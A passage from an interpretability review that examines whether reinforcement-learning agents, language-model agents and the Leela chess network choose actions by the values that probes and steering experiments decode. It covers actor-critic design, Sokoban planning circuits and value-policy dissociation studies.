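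However, they defined a good move as the network's first choice and a bad move as one it ranked low and would almost never play. Any component that affects the scores will tend to have raised the scores of top-ranked moves and lowered the scores of low-ranked ones, whatever it responds to. Grading the moves with a separate chess engine, and comparing good and bad moves that the network scores equally, would show whether the head responds to the value of a knight move or only helps produce the network's ranking.

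## Reinforcement-learning agents that are trained to output a value

In most of the networks described so far, researchers had to search for a value direction. Many reinforcement-learning agents have one by design, because their training requires an estimate of value and the network computes it from the same hidden state that it uses to choose actions. A value probe on such an agent is therefore almost certain to succeed. But the agent can act without the estimate once training ends, so the probe's success is very weak evidence about how the agent chooses.

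### How an actor-critic agent is built

An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The actor gives the policy and the critic estimates the state value. In the common design, shared layers turn an observation, such as a frame of a video game, into a hidden state h, and two small readouts called heads use it. If both heads are linear, they compute

V̂ = w·h + b

z_a = u_a·h

where V̂ is the critic's estimate and z_a is the score of action a. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

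During training, the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The simplest version of this comparison, called the advantage, is

Â = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the critic's estimate was 5, and the action brought a reward of 1 and led to a situation with an estimate of 6. With γ = 1, the advantage is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, so training makes that action more likely in that situation. A negative advantage makes an action less likely. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the return that followed. Both adjustments change the shared layers.

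When the agent runs, only the policy picks actions, so deleting the critic's output weights w and bias b after training would not change the agent's behavior. The shared layers would still carry value information, because the critic was trained to compute its estimate from them. A linear probe on the last shared layer could therefore reproduce that estimate exactly by copying w and b, however the actor picks actions.

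The direction w might overlap with the actor's weights, in which case steering along it would change which action the agent favors. But this would only be a general bias, for example toward jumping whenever things are going well. V̂ estimates the value of a state, so it can't rank the actions unless the agent also predicts where each one leads and compares the resulting states.

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a program that chooses moves by their predicted value in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers first trained an agent that had no model of the game and solved close to 60 percent of its episodes. They recorded 100 million of its frames with the returns that followed, and trained a separate network to predict the return from the frame. A search program then tried out moves in a perfect simulator, used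 this network to score the positions it reached, and took the move with the highest action value. The original agent had played without the search or the separate network. The search program chose by value because the researchers had written it to compare values, and actor-critic training doesn't require an actor to learn such a comparison.

### Separate layers for the actor and the critic

Giving the actor its own layers shows how much value information it picks up without being trained to predict value. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate layers on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The paper measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how separating the layers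 changed the information in the hidden states of an agent trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

| Information in the hidden state | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is on | −20% | +35% |
| State value | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's and critic's layers specialised in different things, but value information rose by about the same amount in both. Garcin and colleagues attribute the actor's increase to the situations the agent visited. The critic influences which actions training reinforces, and the agent with separate layers collected observations that contained more information about value. The actor's layers held nearly the same share of the value information in the observations, 89 percent when shared with the critic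 and 90 percent when separate. The separate critic's layers held 94 percent.

An actor can therefore hold almost as much value information as a critic, even if its layers are never trained on the critic's loss. The 90 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the method sometimes underestimates how much information images contain. The method also counts information in any form, including forms that a linear probe would miss.

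The same paper gives an example in which a perfect actor needs no information about value. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. It earns a reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The best actor needs only two hidden states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The best critic needs one for each possible value, which depends on how many parts remain. If each reward is 1 and three parts remain, the value is 3 whether the next part is good or defective, since an optimal agent will judge it correctly either way. An agent that had access only to the critic's state couldn't tell which parts to accept, and would do best to reject everything so that the episode continues.

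Training an actor to carry more information about value has had mixed results. One extra training objective, which arranges hidden states by differences in value, raised the PPO actor's share of the available value information from 90 to 99 percent, but it generally made agents play worse. It also raised the share of information about the identity of the training level from 52 to 85 percent. An actor that recognises levels can memorise them, so the value information may not have caused the harm. In another algorithm, training the actor's layers to predict value improved play when the training batches were large and varied. Garcin and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from learning features that hold across levels, whatever quantity the layers learn to predict. If so, learning to predict value can improve an actor's play even if the actor never compares values.

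### Features, value and action in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. In 2020, researchers examined an agent they had trained on it for about 2 billion steps. Its last layer had ten outputs, one for value and nine for actions. The coin was the only reward, so the value output estimated the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

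The researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the hidden features that contributed to it. Coins mostly raised the value output, while buzzsaws and enemies mostly lowered it. The value output was sometimes wrong. It rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step when a curved shape in the background resembled a coin, and it fell from 94 to 85 percent when the agent, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behavior.

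These two moments are weak evidence that the agent ignored value. An agent that compared its options by value might have acted the same way, because a false alarm can lower the value of every option by a similar amount.

The researchers then permanently ablated a chosen feature by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read it. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the network failed, by cause.

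| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several causes or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The damage was specific, so the agent's ordinary actions depended on these features. But the agent also had other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. Removing the feature increased these failures by only about 39 percent as much as making buzzsaws invisible did.

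These results don't show that buzzsaws affected the agent's actions by lowering its estimate of value, because the edited layer came before the action and value outputs split, and both depended on the buzzsaw feature. An agent that had only learned to jump when a buzzsaw is near would have failed in the same way after the edit, and its value output would have responded to buzzsaws just as much.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

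A better test needs a situation where the critic's estimate favors one action and the policy favors another. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by changing CoinRun. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

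The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. On this evidence, both outputs could have reflected the same mistaken goal.

To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell once it had passed through. An agent that chose by this estimate should have stopped at the wall, or at least turned back after passing it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going right in every one. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

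This is good evidence that the critic's estimate did not control the agent's actions in these levels. On the training levels, moving right also led to the wall, so ordinary play there could not have distinguished the two goals. The result also does not rule out that the agent chose by a different value, one internal to the actor that rates positions farther to the right more highly.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

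Sokoban is a better game for studying whether an agent compares options, because a player must often choose between routes. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agents in the studies below use a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next and updates it three times before each move. The hidden state contains a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Shared layers feed both an actor and a critic.

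Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted two kinds of probe to each square. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either probe can also predict "never". Across the board, the predictions form connected routes for the agent and the boxes, which the researchers treat as the agent's plan.

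To test whether the plan affects behavior, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the long route's first step to the appropriate square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates, with the standard deviation across five sets of probes in brackets. The random directions had about the same length as the trained ones.

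| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained directions did much better than random ones, especially at layer 3. Random directions still succeeded more than a quarter of the time in five of the six comparisons, and their results varied so much between draws that a comparison with only one of them could have made the trained probes look far better than chance or hardly better at all.

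The edits show that the plan controls behavior, but not how the agent decides between plans. The long route takes more steps and so earns less reward, and an agent that compared the two routes by value would normally reject it. But the researchers reapplied the "never" direction to the short route at every step, which may have removed that route from consideration. If so, the agent would take the long route whether or not it compares routes by value.

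Bush and colleagues report signs that the agent evaluates its plans. In some levels, the probes first decoded a direct route that was impossible, and then a longer one that worked. In others, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets. These are selected examples, and rejecting an impossible route requires only a check that each push is legal. Choosing the better of two possible routes would be stronger evidence that the agent compares routes by value.

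### The search for a comparison of plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for such a comparison in a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They also found a plan that affects the agent's actions, but their edits worked less often than those of Bush and colleagues. On difficult standard levels, editing a box's planned direction changed the push as intended 49 percent of the time. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82 percent. For edits to the agent's own planned direction, the two rates were 7 and 21 percent. Much of the difference is probably because Bush and colleagues used simple levels built for the purpose.

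The researchers then fitted probes to predict the critic's output. A probe that could read the whole board accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the output's variation, depending on the layer, while probes restricted to one square accounted for 41.0 to 79.2 percent. They also looked at the readings on squares along different routes for a pattern that might show the network storing a separate value for each possible plan, and found none.

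They attribute the whole-board probe's accuracy to its counting the squares the agent is going to step on. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, each box placed on a target adds 1, and finishing adds 10. With four boxes to place and a plan of 30 steps, the return before discounting is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. With 40 steps it is 10. Once the network has a plan, the plan's length almost determines the value. A probe can therefore decode value from the plan the network has already chosen, even if value had no part in the choice.

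Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with "low confidence", that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Their caution is justified because they looked for the critic's value, on the critic's scale, and a network could compare plans by a different score. It could also compare them only briefly, or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or compare parts of plans. The researchers acknowledge that the network might search with a different heuristic and that the rest of their evidence is compatible with search.

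Before treating a failed search as evidence that a network does not compare plans, researchers would have to show that their method can find such a comparison in a network known to make one. Alternatively, they could work out how the network selects a plan and check that this mechanism explains the selection without a comparison by value. Researchers have since made considerable progress with the second approach.

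### How the Sokoban network selects a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the same network. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. They identified 59 as path channels. For example, if the channel for pushing a box down is highly active at a square, the network will push a box down when it reaches that square.

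The network builds its plan in stages:

1. Some weights activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend these short segments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked segment and erases it.
4. Where segments in different directions meet at a square, each one inhibits the others, and the most active direction wins.

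The researchers tested the last stage in a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. To test the third stage, the researchers made the activity at a wall positive instead of negative, and the network planned a route through the wall.

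So the network does compare alternatives: it assigns a score to each direction at a square, and the direction with the highest score wins. The earlier search, which looked for the values of whole plans, missed this. The comparison fits the form of the hypothesis that the network picks the option with the largest u(a), but whether the score is value remains an open question.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activity resembles an action value. Targets increase the activity for a direction, obstacles decrease it, and the resulting activity determines which way the box goes. But they also found that the activity doesn't fall as a path gets longer, although every step reduces the reward. The network tends to choose short paths because their segments connect sooner. Suppose two routes to a target are 6 and 10 squares long, and the network extends each by one square from both ends at every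 update. The short route connects after three updates and the long one after five, so the short route may suppress the long one before it is complete.

In ordinary levels, this race usually favors the route that earns more, much as the shopping network's preference for quality usually favors the better option. The winning route can differ from the one that earns more if something gives the longer route a head start. The researchers made the agent take the longer of two paths this way. The inhibition also favors some directions over others, which can settle a tie between routes of equal value.

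They nevertheless call path activity a learned value function that differs from the training reward in harmless ways. That is a reasonable description of a score that directs the agent toward its goal. But the network does not meet the stricter standard of choosing by expected return, because its score leaves out a penalty that the return includes. A more accurate description would be that the network compares paths by how strongly and how early they connect.

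This account is more informative than the failed search, but it is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, so those channels might contain another comparison. Clearing the stored activity of the path channels before each step reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10 percent. The path channels evidently do most of the long-term planning, though the others contribute. The researchers also found the inhibition between directions in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

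The reverse-engineering also suggests how a steering test on this network could give the same kind of false positive as in the shopping network. The critic probably computes its estimate by counting active squares in the path channels, where more squares mean a longer plan and a lower value. A direction fitted to that estimate would then lie partly along those channels, and pushing along it could change the agent's moves by strengthening or weakening parts of its plan.

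## Language-model agents that pass over the better option

Language models have no critic, so researchers who compare an agent's choices with its values must pick a definition of value and fit a probe to it. Luo and colleagues did this with three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes often ranked the better option first when the model chose a worse one, a mismatch the researchers call value-policy dissociation. Their title, *Represented but Not Used*, makes a stronger claim that the experiments only partly support.

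### The grid and the shop

On the five-by-five grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal and can see only the four cells around it. The prompt lists every cell seen so far as free or blocked, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. In the simulated shop, the agent searches and clicks through product pages for up to 15 steps. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well its purchase matches a request.

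The agents often failed to reach the goal. Qwen2.5-7B reached it on only 13 percent of maps and got stuck in a back-and-forth loop on 81 percent. The other two models reached it on 55 and 58 percent.

Grid values came from the shortest remaining distance, and shop values came from 40 sampled continuations. The probes used hidden states from before the model wrote anything. On the grid, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt. In the shop, the probe used the difference between the hidden states at two products' ID codes to predict which product would lead to the higher reward.

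Luo and colleagues compared each probe with a simple rule. The grid rule ranks moves by the number of rows and columns left to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The shop rule ranks products by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. When a known obstacle forced a detour, the grid rule failed, but the grid probe still ranked moves correctly.

### When the probe is right and the policy is wrong

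The table gives the percentage of decisions on which the probe and the model's own top choice were right.

| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
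| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The difference between the two middle columns always equals the probe's accuracy minus the policy's. For Qwen2.5-7B on the grid, it is 97.9 − 41.4 = 56.5 points. Luo and colleagues emphasise how large this difference is, but it shows only that a probe fitted to the right answers was more accurate than a model that was not fitted to them.

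A more informative test is whether the policy did better when the probe was right. If the policy and the probe drew on the same internal estimate of value, they should tend to be right and wrong on the same decisions. On the grid, the probe was wrong too rarely to test this. In the shop, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly on 48 percent of decisions when the probe was right and 53 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 50 and 48 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, and 52 and 72 percent for GPT-OSS. The shop choices show no sign of following the decoded value, which supports the paper's title better than the asymmetry does.

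The way the researchers selected shop decisions limits this evidence. They sampled 48 actions on each page and kept the page only if the model had clicked at least two different products. This excludes pages where the model clicked the same product every time because that product's value was clearly higher. GPT-OSS also writes some reasoning before it acts, so its choice may depend on values it worked out after the probe took its reading.

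### How Natural Value Transport learns its edit

When Luo and colleagues steered along the probe's direction, with the strength set to produce a chosen change in decoded value, the models' choice margin hardly moved. Stronger steering worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for decoding is seldom the best one for steering. A probe can also rely on directions that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that barring probes from such directions improved steering by a median of 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, but lowered accuracy by about three points.

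Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how hidden states differ when values differ. For each pair of products on a page, let Δv be the difference in value and Δh the difference in hidden state. The method looks for a vector b that makes bΔv as close as possible to Δh. With weights w for the pairs and a small constant λ that keeps b from growing too large, the solution is

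b = Σ w Δv Δh / (Σ w Δv² + λ)

This is close to an average of the hidden-state differences, weighted toward pairs with a larger value gap. To raise one product's value relative to another's by δ, the experimenter adds bδ/2 to the first product's hidden state and subtracts bδ/2 from the second's. The edit includes everything that tends to distinguish better products from worse ones, while a probe needs only enough to tell them apart.

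On the grid, the two prompts in each pair differ in one newly seen cell, which is free in one prompt and blocked in the other. Here b becomes a matrix with one column for each of the four moves. The values used to fit it are the probe's readings, not the true distances.

The researchers compared the edit with a random direction of the same length and with a shuffled version. Natural Value Transport moved the choice margin toward the option the probe rated higher more consistently than either control did, mainly in later layers. The shuffled control is much stricter on the grid, where the researchers shuffled the value differences among the pairs before fitting. In the shop, they fitted b to the unshuffled values and then shuffled its coordinates, which gives something close to another random direction. Refitting b to shuffled shop values would test whether matching the values to the hidden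 states mattered.

The shopping network that chooses by quality alone would respond to this method too. If quality and cheapness vary independently and equally, each accounts for half the value difference on average, so b is about (0.5, 0.5). Option B, at (2, 4), is worth 2 more than option A, at (3, 1), but has 1 less quality. An edit for δ = 2 raises B's quality relative to A's by 1 for each unit of strength, so any strength above 1 switches the choice to B. Random and scrambled edits would again mostly have little effect on quality, so the network would pass the test.

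### Better scores with the edit

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick an action at each decision and Natural Value Transport to push the model toward that action. They measured the share of maps solved in the grid and the average reward in the shop.

| Task and model | Episodes | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
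| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Every score improved with steering, though the gain for GPT-OSS on the grid was six maps out of 100 and could be chance. The researchers compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones, so steering may have helped on the grid just by disrupting loops. Qwen2.5-7B looped on 85 percent of the test maps without steering and on 64 percent with it, and almost any disturbance that changes a move can free an agent from a loop. Testing this explanation requires a run with random edits of the same strength.

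The grid controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scored valid move. If the unsteered agents did not get the same help, some of the gain came from this rule.

Even if the edit caused the entire gain, this would show only that the probe contained useful information and that the edit could make the model act on it. The experimenters trained the probe on values they supplied, and its output determined which action the edit favored.

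### Whether the models computed the values

The grid values are calculated as if every unseen cell were free, but the prompt instructs the model not to assume this. An agent that prefers a longer route through known cells to a shorter one through unknown cells therefore counts as wrong by this standard, though it may be following a more cautious value of its own. The frequent loops show that many choices were mistakes, but the table doesn't separate these from cautious choices.

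One way around this problem is to infer the values from the agent's choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did so with GPT-OSS-20B on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. They looked for a linear function g of the model's hidden states such that

P(a) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(g(s_b))

where s_a is the situation that move a leads to. The best g predicted 29 percent of new moves when the model had to answer at once and 45 percent after it had reasoned, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. The same method recovered the structure of an optimal planner's moves much better. On this evidence, the model's moves followed no simple value of the next situation very closely, though a value that looks further ahead could have escaped the method.

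A second problem is that the probe in Luo and colleagues' study may have computed the values from a map. Another linear probe recovered all 25 cells of the known map, each labelled free, blocked or unseen, in 72 to 80 percent of cases. The prompt also gives the agent's position and the goal, which together with the map determine every grid value, and the probe learns how to combine them from its training labels.

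The best evidence against this explanation is that a probe predicted the remaining distance from every cell, including cells where an obstacle forces a detour. Shortest distance is not a linear function of the map, so the model probably did some of the computation. But a hidden state with thousands of numbers contains many combinations of the inputs, and a linear probe might approximate distances on a five-by-five grid from combinations that the model computed for other reasons.

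Better baselines would help settle this. The distance rule ignores obstacles, although the prompt states which neighboring cells are blocked. Luo and colleagues did not fit a linear probe to the information in the prompt or to an untrained copy of the model. They also did not test a separate text-embedding model in the shop, where the meaning of a product's description might predict the reward. A product's place in the search results might also predict the reward.

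Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three language models play repeated two-player games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. Probes on the models' hidden states could estimate the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by being the only one to switch. As a baseline, they gave a linear predictor only the facts in the prompt. It stayed near chance, so the models had computed something that a linear probe could not work out from those facts.

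For the opponent's strategy, though, the prompt baseline came close to the probe, because the strategy is little more than how often the opponent has made each move. The paper's most striking result is that the best response to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. But a player who just counted past moves would probably have gained nearly as much. The models made poor use of the information they were given, but this comparison doesn't show that they had computed a better option and then failed to choose it.

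*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) avoids the dispute over probes because the model wrote down its scores. In a task with several options of unknown reward, the model scored each option from the results so far, adding a bonus for options it had rarely tried. It identified the best-scoring option in 89 percent of its written calculations, yet often chose another. The model had evidently compared the options, though with a formula it had been told to use.

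### Whether the models used the values

To test the second half of their title, Luo and colleagues would need to erase the decoded values and check whether the models chose correctly less often. They report no such test in the paper or its appendices. On the grid, the models chose correctly on 41 to 64 percent of decisions. If erasing the values lowered those figures, it would show that value influenced the models' choices but that something else outweighed it when they chose incorrectly.

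The steering results can't replace this test. A weak effect from the probe's direction may only mean that it was a poor direction to steer along. The stronger effect of Natural Value Transport shows that it can control the agent's choices, but on the grid it may not work through value. The agent sees only neighboring cells, so a newly seen obstacle always blocks one of its four moves. The two prompts in a pair therefore differ in the distances and also in a direct cue against that move. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that more than value may change between the prompts.

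The hidden states may also differ because the model has already started to select a different move. Luo and colleagues' edit works best in late layers at the end of the prompt, where it could simply insert the other move. Natural pairs make the edit less likely to create unnatural states, but they don't separate a move's value from the decision to make it. Pairs in which the values change but the model's choice stays the same would help separate the two.

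Okcu and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from a similar failure. They edited GPT-OSS's hidden states at the last 12 words or word pieces of its reasoning, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire hidden state at those positions with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. They say these results do not show that the information has no causal role.

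Written reasoning had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if the first choice had a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was above 0.95, the model switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases. An agent that reasons in writing may therefore choose partly through the text, and editing a few hidden states could fail to reveal this.

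### The final answer and the next name

Just before a model writes an option's name in its reasoning, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to write that name. A probe for the model's decision could therefore be detecting the next word instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two by testing positions where the model is about to name an option it will not choose.

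On a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, the researchers trained one probe to predict which candidate Qwen3.5-4B would name next and another to predict its final answer. The first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent by chance. The second, using the same hidden states, was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Accuracy in predicting the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first stated that answer in its conclusion, but reached 85.7 percent just before the model wrote it.

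The researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer to the hidden states, and the probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength. A real signal might be weaker or take another form, so the low scores don't show that the model was still undecided.

The order also reversed with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points and the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time. The model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

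The study's main steering test failed a check of whether the method could change the model's answers at all. Before interpreting the results, the researchers steered the model at the place where it writes its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They therefore declared the test uninterpretable, which is more informative than reporting that steering the decision had no effect.

They then swapped whole hidden states between positions in the same reasoning. This made the model name the other candidate next in 70 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the state came from a random position, but the final answer almost never changed. The researchers treat this as exploratory and note that a state taken from just before a name should be expected to produce that name.

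This confusion can't explain why Luo and colleagues' probes succeed when the model chooses wrongly. It is a greater concern for edits like theirs that change the choice, because such an edit may change what the model is about to write without changing how it rates the options.

### Moves that Leela drops in its last layers

A chess network provides clearer evidence that a model can find a good option and then choose another. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines search with a neural network. The network has a policy output that suggests moves and a value output that predicts the game's result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network without the search. They fed the hidden states from each of its 15 layers to the policy output, setting the contributions of later layers to zero, to see which move the network would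 have played if it had stopped at that layer.

In 8,648 chess puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some middle layer but not in its final output. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network also found the rest of the winning line when given the first move. About 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Stopping one layer early would still make the network much weaker overall, lowering its Elo rating in the researchers' tournament from 2,268 to 1,670.

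Unlike Luo and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues removed information to test whether the winning move depended on looking ahead. In one attention head, they cut the single connection that carries information from the square of the player's second move in the winning line to the square of the first. They examined 2,068 puzzles in which the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer and patching had shown signs of look-ahead. After they cut the connection, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all 4,095 other connections in the head. When they also cut a backup connection in another head, the figure rose from 29.9 to 44.4 percent. The middle layers therefore relied on looking ahead to find the move in a substantial share of these puzzles.

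The researchers attribute the later switch to a preference for safe play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the solutions to 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, far more than expected from random directions. But on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than release suppressed solutions. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so any push toward aggressive play should help, whether or not caution caused the original mistakes.

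The researchers played each move and ran Leela again on the new position. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. At the puzzle position itself, the value output put the chance of winning at only 21.6 percent on average, compared with 75.6 percent after the correct move. The results may therefore not show that Leela rated the winning move higher when it chose a different one.

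The low estimate makes sense for a state value, which averages over the moves the policy is likely to play. The policy gave the winning move an average probability of only 16.9 percent, so that move contributed about 13 points to the average chance of winning, and the other moves together added about 10. The total, 23.0 percent, is close to the 21.6 percent that the network predicted directly. The network's value output was therefore consistent with its policy, even though the policy gave too little probability to the winning move.

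The last layers overrode a preference for the winning move, which the middle layers had reached partly by looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues did not test whether the middle layers also compared the moves by their expected results. Probing those layers for the value of each move, then running a removal test like the one on look-ahead, could show whether Leela had rated the winning move higher before it chose another.
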